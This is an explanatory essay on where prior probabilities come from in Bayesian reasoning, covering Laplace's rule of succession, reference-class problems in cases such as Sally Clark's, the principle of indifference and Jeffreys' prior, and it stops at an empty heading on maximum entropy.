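# Prior probabilities for unknown causes: whether Bayes' theorem can supply them, and when they matter

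## What does Bayes' theorem do, and what does it need to be given?

Bayes' theorem relates the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence to its probability beforehand. Doctors use it to interpret test results, statisticians use it to estimate quantities they can't observe directly, and many philosophers of science treat it as the core of an account of how evidence supports a theory. It needs two kinds of input: how strongly the hypothesis predicts the evidence, and how probable the hypothesis was at the start, which is called the prior probability, or prior. A prior is easy to find for a disease that affects one adult in a hundred. For a new theory in physics, an accident of a kind that has never happened, or a cause that nobody has thought of, it's far from obvious where the prior should come from, and people have argued about this for more than two centuries.

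### The theorem, and one test under four priors

Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. The prior, written P(H), is the probability of H before anyone takes E into account. The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of H once they have; the upright bar stands for "given". The likelihood, P(E | H), is how probable E is if H is true. The ordinary form of the theorem is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

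where P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, counting both the cases where H is true and the cases where it is false:

P(E) = P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)

The word "likelihood" can mislead here, because it refers to the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, not the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses mortality figures to show how much the two can differ. Of the Americans who died in 2000, 57% were 75 or older, but only about 8% of Americans in that age group died that year.

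The standard illustration is a medical test. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a group of patients with one sick person for every four healthy ones, and a test that comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. Out of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive. So 42 patients test positive, and 18 of them, or about 43%, are sick.

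The same sum is quicker in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, here "sick" against "healthy". The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under the other. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For this test the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. A positive result triples the odds of sickness, whoever the patient is. What the tripled odds amount to depends on who walked in:

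| Share of the group who are sick | Prior odds | Odds after a positive test | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 : 1 | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| 1 in 5 | 1 : 4 | 3 : 4 | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 : 99 | 3 : 99 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 : 9,999 | 3 : 9,999 | 0.03% |

The test is the same in every row. A doctor in a specialist clinic and a doctor screening a whole town can see the same positive result, agree on the test's accuracy, and rightly reach opposite conclusions about the patient.

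Likelihoods can depend on priors too, which matters a good deal for unknown causes. "Healthy" covers many more specific conditions, some of which may set off the test more often than others, so the 30% is an average over all of them. A hypothesis like this is called composite, and its likelihood depends on how much weight each specific hypothesis within it gets. Those weights are themselves priors. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten. A fair coin does this about 4.4% of the time. If "the coin is biased" means that it lands heads 80% of the time, the result has a probability of 30%, and the odds of bias go up about sevenfold. If "biased" means that every rate of heads from 0 to 100% is equally probable, the result has an average probability of 9.1%, and the odds only double. So a person who agrees to start at even odds still has to choose a prior over the rates of heads.

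### Why nobody disputes the theorem

Bayes' theorem follows from two ways of writing the probability that H and E are both true, P(H) × P(E | H) and P(E) × P(H | E). Setting these equal and dividing by P(E) gives the theorem. In the mortality example, 1.36 million of the 16.6 million Americans aged 75 or older died in 2000, which is 8.2%. Multiplying the overall death rate by the 57% of deaths that were in this age group, then dividing by the group's share of the population, also gives 8.2%. The encyclopedia entry on the theorem describes it as "a mathematical triviality", though a very useful one.

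The rules of probability keep a set of probabilities consistent with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with a person who has a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its denial. Going by those numbers, the person should be happy to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it's false. The two tickets together cost $105 and are certain to return only $100. Credences of 0.75 and 0.25 would avoid this sure loss, but so would 0.01 and 0.99, or any other pair that adds up to 1. Avoiding a sure loss therefore does almost nothing to determine which prior to choose.

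When a hypothesis entails the evidence, and the evidence wasn't already certain, seeing the evidence must raise the probability of the hypothesis for anyone who gave it a prior above zero. How far it rises depends partly on that prior. For example, general relativity entails that the Sun bends passing starlight, and astronomers saw the bending during the eclipse of 1919. Suppose two physicists both thought the bending had a one in ten chance of appearing if the theory was wrong. If one started at 50% and the other at 1%, the first should now be at 91% and the second at 9%.

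Where there is no entailment, the prior can even determine whether evidence raises or lowers a hypothesis's probability. The same encyclopedia entry describes a field worker who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Most people would become more confident that the next one will be black. But someone who started out certain that the local population consisted of 101 ravens, exactly one of them white, would have to conclude that the next new bird is the white one. That starting opinion is strange, but the rules of probability allow it.

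Bayes' theorem relates probabilities that a person holds at one time. Learning requires a separate norm, which philosophers call conditionalization. Under this norm, a person who learns E and nothing else should adopt their old P(H | E) as their new probability for H. Most Bayesians (people who model rational belief with probabilities) accept it. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, states that the rule gives a person exact new probabilities provided that they already had exact ones before the evidence arrived.

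### What Bayes and Laplace assumed

Thomas Bayes, an English minister and mathematician, may have come to the problem through religion. The philosopher David Hume had argued that the improbability of a miracle outweighs the probability that witnesses reported it accurately. According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), Bayes began his calculations in 1748 or 1749 to address Hume's argument, then put the work aside. After his death, his friend Richard Price found the manuscript and sent it to the Royal Society.

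In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763), Bayes set out to infer an unknown probability from a record of successes and failures. He imagined throwing a ball onto a level table and drawing a line through the place where it stopped. Someone then throws a second ball repeatedly and counts a success each time it stops on a chosen side of the line. The task is to infer the line's position from the count alone. The prior is that the line was as likely to fall in one strip as in any other of the same width, because the table is level.

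Bayes' prior for the table is unobjectionable, because it rests on the physical fact that the table is level. In a note, the Scholium, he extended the same prior to any event about whose probability "we absolutely know nothing". He reasoned that in such a case he had no more cause to expect one number of successes than another, and that on the table, too, every number of successes from none to all is equally probable before the first throw. According to Price's covering letter, Bayes had at first simply postulated the even spread of prior probability, but then worried that not everyone would find the postulate reasonable and moved it out of the mathematics and into the note. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, reads the prior throughout the essay as describing a physical set-up and not a belief. That reading fits the table very well but fits the Scholium less well, since there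 the prior rests on having no reason to think otherwise.

Bayes's essay does not contain the modern formula, as Fienberg (2006) notes in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*. Bayes proved the rule for conditional probability and solved one special case. The general method spread through Pierre-Simon Laplace, who published a memoir on the probability of causes at 25, apparently without knowing of Bayes. *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986) calls it the first widely read presentation of the subject. Laplace's principle was that, given an event, the probability of each possible cause is proportional to the probability of the event given that cause.

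That principle includes no prior, and it holds only if all the causes start out equally probable. Kuusela (2012), in *Laplace*, dates Laplace's proof of the general version, which allows unequal starting probabilities, to 1814, forty years after the memoir. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 translation), Laplace says that if the causes are not equally probable beforehand, each likelihood must be multiplied by the prior probability of its cause.

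One of Laplace's examples in that essay shows how starting with equal probabilities affects the answer. An urn holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. Either the urn holds one ball of each colour, and two whites had a probability of 1/4, or both balls are white and the result was certain. Laplace concluded that the probabilities of the two hypotheses are 1/5 and 4/5. But if whoever filled the urn tossed a coin to choose the colour of each ball, a mixed urn is twice as likely as an all-white one, and the same two draws give 1/3 and 2/3. Laplace's answer is right if the two kinds of urn were equally likely before the draws, and we can't tell from the draws whether they were.

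### Three things a probability can mean

In his *Mémoire sur les probabilités*, written in 1778, Laplace distinguished probabilities based on a coin's symmetry or on long repetition from those he called relative to the state of our knowledge. For example, if nobody knows anything about the skill of two players, each has a probability of 1/2 of winning. According to Fienberg, at least six writers between 1837 and 1843, including Poisson, Cournot and John Stuart Mill, independently distinguished the probabilities of things from the probabilities of our beliefs about things. Writers today commonly divide the probabilities of beliefs into two kinds, which gives three meanings of probability, and the question "does this hypothesis have a prior?" has a different answer under each.

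On the first meaning, a probability is a frequency: how often something occurs in a series of similar cases. The patient in the clinic has a prior in this sense, the one-in-five rate in the group the patient came from, provided we can say which group that is. General relativity has no such prior, because it is either true or false and there is no collection of universes in which physicists could count how often it holds. The same goes for many one-off events. In *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*, Lopez gives the example of the claim that Napoleon's conquest of Europe would have succeeded had he stayed out of Russia in winter. It's hard even to say which cases one would count to find a frequency for that.

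A probability can also be a person's credence. In that case, everyone with an opinion about general relativity has their own prior for it. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who worked out this approach in the 1920s, tied credences to betting. Someone with a credence of one half in rain tomorrow will accept any bet on rain at even odds or better. A prior of this kind always seems available, and it is a fact about a person's state of mind. Strevens allows that one can reasonably doubt whether people have precise credences for every scientific theory. Even if they do, two people may have different credences without either having made a mistake in probability.

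On the third meaning, a probability measures how strongly a body of information supports a claim, whatever anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* develops the theorem this way, as a logic of evidential support. Here a new theory does have a prior, which is the support it gets from everything known before the new evidence, and a person can be wrong about it. The difficulty is working it out. The patient's prior is fairly clear, since knowing only that one in five of the group is sick supports "this one is sick" to degree one fifth. But there is no obvious way to calculate a prior for general relativity in 1915.

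Many disagreements about priors arise because people mean different things by "probability". A statistician who says that a theory has no prior probability may mean a frequency, while a physicist who says that it has a low one may mean a credence, and both may be right.

### The dispute

Critics say that when no frequency is available, the prior is an invented number, and the posterior depends on that invention. In the nineteenth century, George Boole, John Venn and others objected to giving unknown causes equal probabilities. Statisticians kept doing it, largely because nobody had a systematic alternative, according to Fienberg. Ritov, a present-day critic, calls a posterior without a firmly grounded prior *creatio ex nihilo*, creation out of nothing. He distinguishes priors that record what a statistician really believes, priors chosen because they are customary or easy to compute with,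 and priors that describe how the thing under study came about, as with the level table. Only this last, physical kind is uncontroversial, and he doubts that people who use it should be called Bayesians.

Defenders have two replies. One is that reason constrains the choice of prior. Objective Bayesians hold that credences must be unbiased as well as consistent, and that a person with no reason to favour one possibility over another should spread them evenly, though this rule has also drawn objections. The other reply comes more naturally to subjective Bayesians, who permit any consistent prior. They can say that people may start with different priors because enough shared evidence will bring their credences together.

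Ritov concedes to this second reply that a posterior is acceptable if all reasonable priors lead to practically the same one. Ten positive results from the test above would multiply the odds of sickness by about 59,000 if their errors were independent. A patient whose prior probability of sickness was one in two would then almost certainly be sick, and one who started at one in 10,000 would have a probability of about 86%. One who started at one in a million would still be below 6%. The critic can therefore ask anyone who puts a prior on a new theory or an unprecedented event how far apart the reasonable priors are and whether evidence that strong will ever arrive.

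## When can a prior be taken from a record of similar cases?

The clinic patient has a prior because someone counted how many of the people who come to that clinic are sick and found that one in five are. The base rate of something is how often it occurs in a set of similar cases, called the reference class. Using a base rate as a prior means treating the new case like a random draw from that class.

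Priors for human conduct can often be taken from records, because people steal, lie, pad insurance claims and misread dosages for much the same reasons year after year, and police forces, insurers and hospitals keep count. Suppose an insurer's files show that 2 in every 100 claims are fraudulent, and that missing receipts are ten times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones. The prior odds of fraud are 2 to 98. A missing receipt raises them to 20 to 98, a probability of about 17%. There is no comparable record from which to take a prior for a new theory of gravity.

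A prior of this kind can be factually wrong. Sesardic (2007) points out in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* that it is prior only to the details of the particular case and comes from data about a population. The insurer's files include only the frauds that investigators caught. If investigators missed as many as they caught, the prior should be 4 in 100, and a missing receipt raises the probability of fraud to about 29%.

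### The Sally Clark case

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost her son Christopher at 11 weeks old in 1996 and her son Harry at 8 weeks just over a year later. In 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. Roy Meadow, a paediatrician, testified for the prosecution about cot death (sudden infant death syndrome), which is a death that stays unexplained after a full investigation. A large government-funded study had put the rate at about 1 in 1,300 babies overall, and at 1 in 8,543 in families with no smoker, a wage earner and a mother over 26.

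Meadow multiplied 1/8,543 by itself and told the jury that the chance of two such deaths in the family was about 1 in 73 million. According to the 2003 appeal judgment, which The National Archives publishes, he added that this would happen by chance about once every hundred years and compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National, a horse race, four years running.

Squaring is correct only if one cot death in a family does not make another more probable. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) objected that nobody had shown this, and that unknown genetic or environmental factors could well make a second death much more likely. The study itself stated that its figures took no account of other factors running in families, but the jury didn't see that text. The appeal judges also noted that Britain ran a programme to guard against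 second cot deaths, though the risk would have been small enough to ignore if Meadow's figure was right.

Even a correct figure would have been only the probability that a family of this kind would suffer two cot deaths. The jury needed the probability that two deaths which had already happened were cot deaths. Treating the first as the probability that Clark was innocent is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Two infant deaths in one family are improbable, so any explanation of them is improbable too. If two cot deaths had a chance of 1 in 73 million and two murders a chance of 1 in 730 million, cot death would still be ten times as probable an explanation as murder.

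So the prior odds have to compare two rare events, as Ray Hill, a mathematician at Salford University, did in his 2004 paper *Multiple sudden infant deaths*. England and Wales had about 30 infant homicides a year among 650,000 births, or 1 in 21,700. Cot deaths, at 1 in 1,300, were about 17 times as common. For a second death, Hill estimated that a sibling's risk of cot death was five to ten times the usual one, according to a document from the Folbigg Inquiry, an Australian review of another mother's convictions. He put the probability that a parent who had killed one baby would kill another at 0.0078. If the sibling's risk is near the lower end of that range, the probability of a double cot death is about 1 in 300,000 and that of a double murder about 1 in 2.8 million. That gives prior odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of cot death, or a probability of 90%.

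Philip Dawid, a statistician at University College London, suggested that medical findings like those presented at the trial were five times as probable if the children had been murdered as if they had died of cot death. The odds of 9 to 1 in favor of cot death then become 9 to 5, which leaves a 64% probability of cot death, too high to justify a conviction.

Sesardic accepts the method but disputes the inputs. Some recorded cot deaths are undetected murders, since a post-mortem can't distinguish a cot death from smothering with a soft object. Experts mostly estimate the share at 5% to 20%. Recorded cot deaths far outnumber recorded murders, so reclassifying even 10% of them as murders more than doubles the murders and lowers the odds of cot death over murder for a single death from about 16 to 1 to 5.6 to 1. Sesardic also raises the chance of a second killing from 0.78% to 10%, because a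 mother whose first killing passed as a natural death still has charge of the next baby. He cites paediatric researchers who found little or no extra risk of cot death among later siblings. With these inputs, double murder is 25 times as probable as double cot death before anyone looks at the medical evidence.

| Recorded cot deaths that are really murders | Risk of a second cot death | Chance of a second killing | Prior odds |
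|---|---|---|---|
| None (Hill) | About 6 times the usual | 0.78% | 9 : 1 for cot death |
| 10% | 5 times the usual | 0.78% | 2.5 : 1 for cot death |
| 10% | 4 times the usual | 10% | 6.5 : 1 for murder |
| 10% (Sesardic) | The usual | 10% | 25 : 1 for murder |

The result depends most on the chance of a second killing, which also has the poorest record behind it, since nobody can follow up parents whose first killing went undetected. Sesardic's 10% is a guess taken from *Beyond reasonable doubt* (Joyce 2002). Joyce assumed that double murders were a tenth as common as single ones and thought this was almost certainly too high. Even so, Joyce's rough calculation put the probability of natural deaths above two thirds, because Joyce took double cot deaths to be far more common than Sesardic does.

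Researchers counted repeat deaths directly by following families after a first cot death. They found 18 families with two cot deaths and two with probable covert double homicides, again a ratio of 9 to 1, according to Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*. Sesardic objects that some families opted out and that the study counted several suspicious deaths as natural. A 2020 update, which Medical Xpress covered, put the rate of sudden unexpected death after a previous one at nearly 4 per 1,000 births, more than ten times the national rate of unexplained infant death. That rate includes unexpected deaths of every kind, so the tenfold ratio probably overstates how often cot death itself recurs. These counts favour Hill's end of the table, but they don't establish how many murders were mistaken for natural deaths.

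The 9 to 1 comparison also leaves out deaths from infection, which are neither cot deaths nor murders. The pathologist who examined Harry had found bacteria in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, which is normally sterile, and had not told the defence. An expert testified in 2003 that an overwhelming infection was the most likely cause of death. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions mainly because the jury had never heard the evidence of infection. The judges added that the statistics alone would probably have been enough to overturn the verdict.

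### One case, many reference classes

The Clark babies belonged to the class of all babies, where the rate of cot death was 1 in 1,300, and to the class of babies in affluent non-smoking families, where it was 1 in 8,543. Both were boys, who account for nearly two thirds of cot deaths. If Christopher's death was a cot death, Harry also belonged to the class of babies with a sibling who had died that way, where Hill's estimates give a rate between 1 in 130 and 1 in 260. The rates for these classes differ by a factor of up to 65.

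Deciding which cases count as similar is known as the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any individual thing has indefinitely many properties, so it belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ from one class to the next. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach, who held that all probabilities are frequencies, gave the best-known advice on the problem, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

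Reichenbach's rule works when one class lies inside another. If all we know about a baby is that the family is affluent and doesn't smoke, 1 in 8,543 is a better prior than 1 in 1,300. The rule fails when two classes overlap but neither contains the other, as with affluent non-smoking families and families that have already had a cot death. Harry belongs to both, so his narrowest class is the overlap, and the study had no rate for it. The rule also sets no minimum number of cases for statistics to be reliable. Each added detail shrinks the class, until it holds only the case in question and there are no similar cases left to take a prior from.

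A narrow class can also mislead if its features are chosen selectively or if it is applied to only one of the possible causes. Meadow's class used features that made cot death less likely and left out the babies' sex, which made it more likely. The features he used also make murder less likely. Joyce points out that most mothers who kill their children are poor or alone, or already known to social services. Anyone who uses the narrow class for cot death must therefore use it for murder too, but Sesardic could find no reliable murder rate for such families. Sesardic used the general population for both, which was sensible because it made the two rates comparable.

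### Does another view of probability escape the problem?

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that this problem affects the other main views of probability as well as the view that probabilities are frequencies.

The classical view, which Laplace held, defines probability as the share of equally possible cases, so a probability depends on which cases one lists, as it did with Laplace's two-ball urn. On the logical view, a probability depends on the body of information chosen and, in some versions, on the language used to state it. The propensity view takes a probability to be the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, which requires deciding what counts as the same set-up. For a coin toss, it isn't obvious whether the set-up includes the thumb and the wind.

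Hájek argues that the reference class problem poses a dilemma for subjectivists too, although they seem to avoid it because a person can simply have a credence. If credences ought to match known frequencies, subjectivists must still choose which frequencies. If credences need only be consistent, the problem disappears, but so does any explanation of why a probability is a good guide to what to believe or do. Hájek calls accounts of the second kind "no-theory" theories.

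Hájek responds to this problem by treating conditional probability as the basic notion. On this view, "the probability that this baby dies of cot death" is incomplete, much as "Leeds is north of" is incomplete. The probability given an affluent non-smoking family can differ from the probability given a previous cot death without the two conflicting. Hájek concedes that this settles only what probabilities are. Someone who has to act, such as a juror, still needs to know which probability to use.

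Doctors face the reference class problem when they estimate a probability for a single patient. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) replies to a proposal that such a probability makes sense once we read it as a credence. It argues that this reading doesn't help, because we still have to work out which objective facts should fix the credence.

### Letting the data choose the class

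This question arose in the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught at Kennedy airport in New York with 427 grams of heroin in balloons he had swallowed. There was evidence of seven earlier trips, and his sentence depended on the total weight he had carried. Prosecutors estimated that weight from the loads of other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Shonubi also belonged to other groups, including toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody proposed using their record to estimate the weight.

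The legal scholar Edward Cheng (2009) proposed that courts treat the choice of a class as a choice between statistical models. Statisticians' standard methods for comparing models reward a good fit to the data and penalise needless complexity. A court only has to choose the better of the classes that the two sides put forward, not find the best possible class.

In a reply to Cheng, the philosopher James Franklin drew on feature selection, a technique from data mining. He argued that the right class is the one defined by every feature relevant to the outcome, and that relevance can be measured. An analyst keeps the recorded features that vary with the outcome, then drops any that add no information once the others are included. For example, the analyst would drop being a toll collector if it doesn't help predict the weight of heroin a smuggler carries. The analyst would also drop the day of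 the week on which a baby was born, even though it would narrow the class.

This works well for irrelevant features, but less well for relevant features that rarely occur together. An analyst with data on both family type and previous cot death would keep both features, and would then need either enough families of the same type with a previous cot death to count, or an assumption about how the two effects combine. Meadow made such an assumption when he squared the probability of a single cot death.

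### Many predictions, and one

Hospitals and insurers make thousands of predictions, so they can settle much of the disagreement by counting outcomes. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that each give every patient a probability of readmission within twelve weeks. In every group the staff thought to check, such as smokers or people over 70, each model's average prediction matches the share who came back. Yet for one group of 1,000 patients the first model gives 30% and the second gives 10%. Those patients are themselves a reference class, so the hospital can count how many came back. If 180 did, the first model was 12 points too high and the second 8 points too low. At least one model had to be wrong whatever the count, because their predictions were 20 points apart.

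A theorem in computer science generalises the example. Suppose two models differ by more than some margin for more than a small share of people. Split those people by which model gives the higher number. One group must contain at least half of them, and the data for that group must contradict at least one model. Shifting that model's predictions for the group by its average error there lowers its average squared error. Squared error can't fall below zero, so after a limited number of corrections the two models must agree within the margin for nearly everyone, and neither has become less accurate. Bringing two reasonably good models within five percentage points of each other for 95% of people takes on the order of 800 corrections and 34,000 records.

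The guarantee applies to the population, not to any one patient. A particular patient may be among the 5% for whom the models still disagree. Even where the models agree, both may be giving the average for a mixed group, and the patient may be far from that average. The argument depends on counting outcomes in a large group, and one patient has only one outcome. Someone must also find out how the cases ended. The hospital learns which patients came back, but nobody learns how many cot deaths were murders, and there will never be 34,000 families in which a parent has killed one baby and is bringing up another.

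### When jurors supply the prior

English judges had to decide whether a jury could be asked for a prior in the case of Denis Adams, who was charged with rape because of a DNA match. The prosecution put the chance that an unrelated man would match at 1 in 200 million, while the defence argued that it could be as high as 1 in 2 million. No other evidence pointed to Adams. The victim did not identify him, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi.

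Peter Donnelly, a statistician for the defence, explained Bayes' theorem to the jury so that they could weigh all this together. The usual illustration starts from about 150,000 local men of a suitable age and a 75% chance that the attacker was local, which gives Adams a prior of 1 in 200,000. If the victim's failure to identify him was nine times as probable given innocence, and the alibi twice as probable, the odds fall to 1 in 3.6 million. Guilt is then about 98% probable using the prosecution's DNA figure and about 36% probable using the defence's.

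The jury convicted, but in 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not told jurors how to weigh the evidence if they preferred not to use the theorem. At the retrial the jurors had a questionnaire to help them put a number on each item of evidence, and they convicted again. The Court of Appeal upheld that verdict in 1997 and said Bayes' theorem had no place in a jury's deliberations on evidence of this kind. It thought the method drew jurors into needless theory and away from their proper task of judging the evidence by common sense and their knowledge of the world.

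The judges did not dispute the theorem, but they had a point about the inputs. The count of local men came from a record of sorts, but "nine times as probable" did not, and each juror could easily have chosen a different number. Keeping the numbers from jurors doesn't remove the prior, however. According to *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments*, DNA analysts in paternity cases often assume that the man is as likely as not to be the father, so a likelihood ratio of a million becomes a reported probability of 0.999999. If we knew beforehand only that he was one of 100,000 men in the city, the same test would give a probability of about 91%.

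## Can a rule supply a prior when there is no record?

A DNA analyst who starts a paternity case at even odds, with no figures on how often tested men turn out to be fathers, is applying the principle of indifference. This rule assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another, so if exactly one of k possibilities is true, each gets 1/k. The Swiss mathematician Jakob Bernoulli, who died in 1705, called it the principle of non-sufficient reason, and the economist John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in 1921, according to *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018).

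Michael Huemer argues for the rule in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*. If a probability measures how much reason a person has to believe something, then someone with no reason to prefer A to B has equal reason to believe each, so the two probabilities must be equal. Huemer thinks the rule is close to being true by definition. The argument does assume that reasons for belief come in amounts that we can always compare. The rule also fails for an infinite list, such as all the whole numbers, because equal probabilities add up to zero if each is zero and to more than one if each is above zero.

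For a continuous range, such as a length between 0 and 2 cm, the usual extension is a uniform prior, which gives equal stretches of the range equal probability.

### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised a problem that shows how the principle of indifference can go wrong. In the version in Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference*, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 cm. A uniform prior over side length gives 1/2. But those same cubes are the ones with a volume under 1 cubic centimetre, and volumes run from 0 to 8, so a uniform prior over volume gives 1/8. A uniform prior over the area of a face, which runs from 0 to 4 square centimetres, gives 1/4. All three answers come from applying the principle correctly to the same question.

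*Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that a finite list of outcomes can cause the same trouble as a continuous quantity, because it may be the wrong list. Laplace's two-ball urn was an example, since assigning equal probability to each kind of urn gave a different answer from assigning equal probability to each ball's colour. Huemer imagines a playing card in a stranger's pocket. The probability that it's the four of clubs is 1/52 if every card is equally probable. It is 1/6 if we first divide the possibilities into "three", "four" and "something else", and then divide the fours into clubs and other suits. Here the first list is plainly better, but it's hard to say what makes length a better choice than volume. The standard theory of probability doesn't settle the choice because, as *The Principles of Probability* (2025) points out, it contains no rigorous version of the principle, and so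 no test for separating valid uses from invalid ones.

### The rule of succession

Applied to an unknown chance, the principle gives a formula for predicting the next case from past ones. Suppose some event has the same unknown chance c of happening each year, and that, given c, what happens in one year has no effect on the next. Put a uniform prior on c between 0 and 1. For any particular c, the probability of n quiet years in a row is (1 − c)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of c gives

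∫₀¹ (1 − c)ⁿ dc = 1/(n + 1)

By the same sum, the probability of n + 1 quiet years is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by the probability of n quiet years, 1/(n + 1), gives the probability that another quiet year follows, (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the probability of an event is 1/(n + 2). Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the general version, Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for an event next year after s events in n years. After 80 years without an event, the probability is 1 in 82.

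Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Taking the Earth to be 5,000 years old, he counted 1,826,213 sunrises and put the probability that the Sun would fail to rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. He added that the figure suited only someone who knew nothing of how sunrises come about, a condition that critics tended to leave out. One critic pointed out that the rule gives a ten-year-old child a 1 in 12 chance of dying within the year and an 80-year-old man only 1 in 82. But the rule doesn't apply to human lifespans, because we know a great deal about them and the chance of death isn't the same every year.

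With no record, n is zero and the rule gives 1/2. For a new type of power station on the day it opens, that means a probability of 1/2 that it has an accident in its first year. If we count in months, the rule gives 1/2 for the first month. But a uniform prior over the monthly chance makes the probability of twelve quiet months 1/13, so the probability of an accident in the first year is 12/13. The two answers can't both be right, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. The choice of unit matters most when there is no record, which is the case the rule was needed for. After 80 quiet years, the two ways of counting almost agree on the probability of an accident in the next year, at 1 in 82 counting by years and about 1 in 81 counting by months.

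Another way to be indifferent is to treat every possible sequence of eventful and quiet years as equally probable, instead of spreading probability over the chance. Two sequences of 81 years begin with 80 quiet ones, and one of these ends with an eventful year. So after 80 quiet years the probability of an event next year is still 1/2, and no amount of experience will change it. As Norton recounts in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap began with an assignment of this kind, then adjusted it so that past cases would support predictions about new ones.

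The uniform prior over the chance c allows learning, but it makes it impossible to learn that the event never happens. That would mean c is exactly zero, and a uniform prior gives any single value a probability of zero. Bayes' theorem calculates the posterior by multiplying the prior, so the posterior is zero too. After n quiet years, the probability that the next k are all quiet is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which falls towards zero as k grows. After 80 quiet years, it is about 50% for the next 80 years and 1% for the next 8,000. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, makes the same point about the Sun. It becomes almost certain that the Sun will rise tomorrow, but the probability that it will rise forever stays at zero. The usual remedy, which the English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys adopted in his *Theory of Probability* (1939), is to set some probability aside at the start for the law that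 the event never happens, but indifference over the chance gives no reason to do that.

### Jeffreys' prior

Jeffreys also wanted priors that wouldn't depend on how a scientist chose to express a quantity. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2009) reviews his proposals. For a quantity that can only be positive, he used a prior density proportional to 1 divided by the quantity. This gives every doubling the same probability, so a side is as likely to be between 1/2 and 1 cm as between 1 and 2 cm.

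Giving each doubling of the side equal probability removes the conflict between length and volume. Doubling the side multiplies the volume by eight, which is three doublings, so each doubling of the volume also gets equal probability. But there are infinitely many doublings between 0 and 2 cm, and they can't all have the same share, so someone has to choose a smallest cube. If its side is 1/4 cm, there are three doublings up to 2 cm, two of them below 1 cm, and the probability that the side is under 1 cm is 2/3, whether calculated by length or by volume. If the smallest side is 1/1,024 cm, the probability is 10/11. As Robert and colleagues note, this prior also keeps its form only under some transformations, such as squaring, cubing or taking the reciprocal. Physicists mostly need those, because some experiments measure the charge of the electron and others its square.

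Jeffreys later found a general rule that works for any smooth change in how the unknown quantity is expressed. It needs a sampling model, which gives the probability of each possible observation for each value of the unknown quantity. The model determines the Fisher information, which measures how sharply these probabilities change when the unknown quantity changes slightly. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, so it puts more probability where neighbouring values are easier to distinguish from the data.

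To apply the rule to the cubes, we have to know how someone will measure them. Suppose an inspector uses a ruler with the same typical error at every length. Then the rule gives a uniform prior over side length, and the answer is 1/2. Restating that prior in terms of volume doesn't change the answer. But if the inspector instead weighs the cubes on a scale with the same typical error at every weight, the rule gives a uniform prior over volume, and the answer is 1/8. The answer now depends on the measuring instrument instead of on whether we describe the cubes by length or volume, and it's odd that a prior for the next cube should depend on how someone will measure it.

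For an unknown yearly chance c, Jeffreys' prior is proportional to 1/√(c(1 − c)), which puts more probability close to 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does. The rule of succession then becomes (s + 1/2)/(n + 1). After 80 years without an event, the probability of an event next year is 1 in 162, about half of what the uniform prior gives. The table compares the probabilities that different priors give for an event in the coming year.

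| Prior | With no record | After 80 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the yearly chance | 1/2 | 1/82 |
| Uniform over the monthly chance | 12/13 | about 1/81 |
| Jeffreys' prior for the yearly chance | 1/2 | 1/162 |
| Every sequence of years equally probable | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Jeffreys didn't always follow his own rule. When a problem has many unknown averages and one unknown spread, the rule can give a badly wrong estimate of the spread if there are few observations per average, and he used a simpler prior instead. Robert and colleagues quote him as saying, about another problem, that none of several candidate priors was clearly better than a uniform distribution.

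### Maximum entropy

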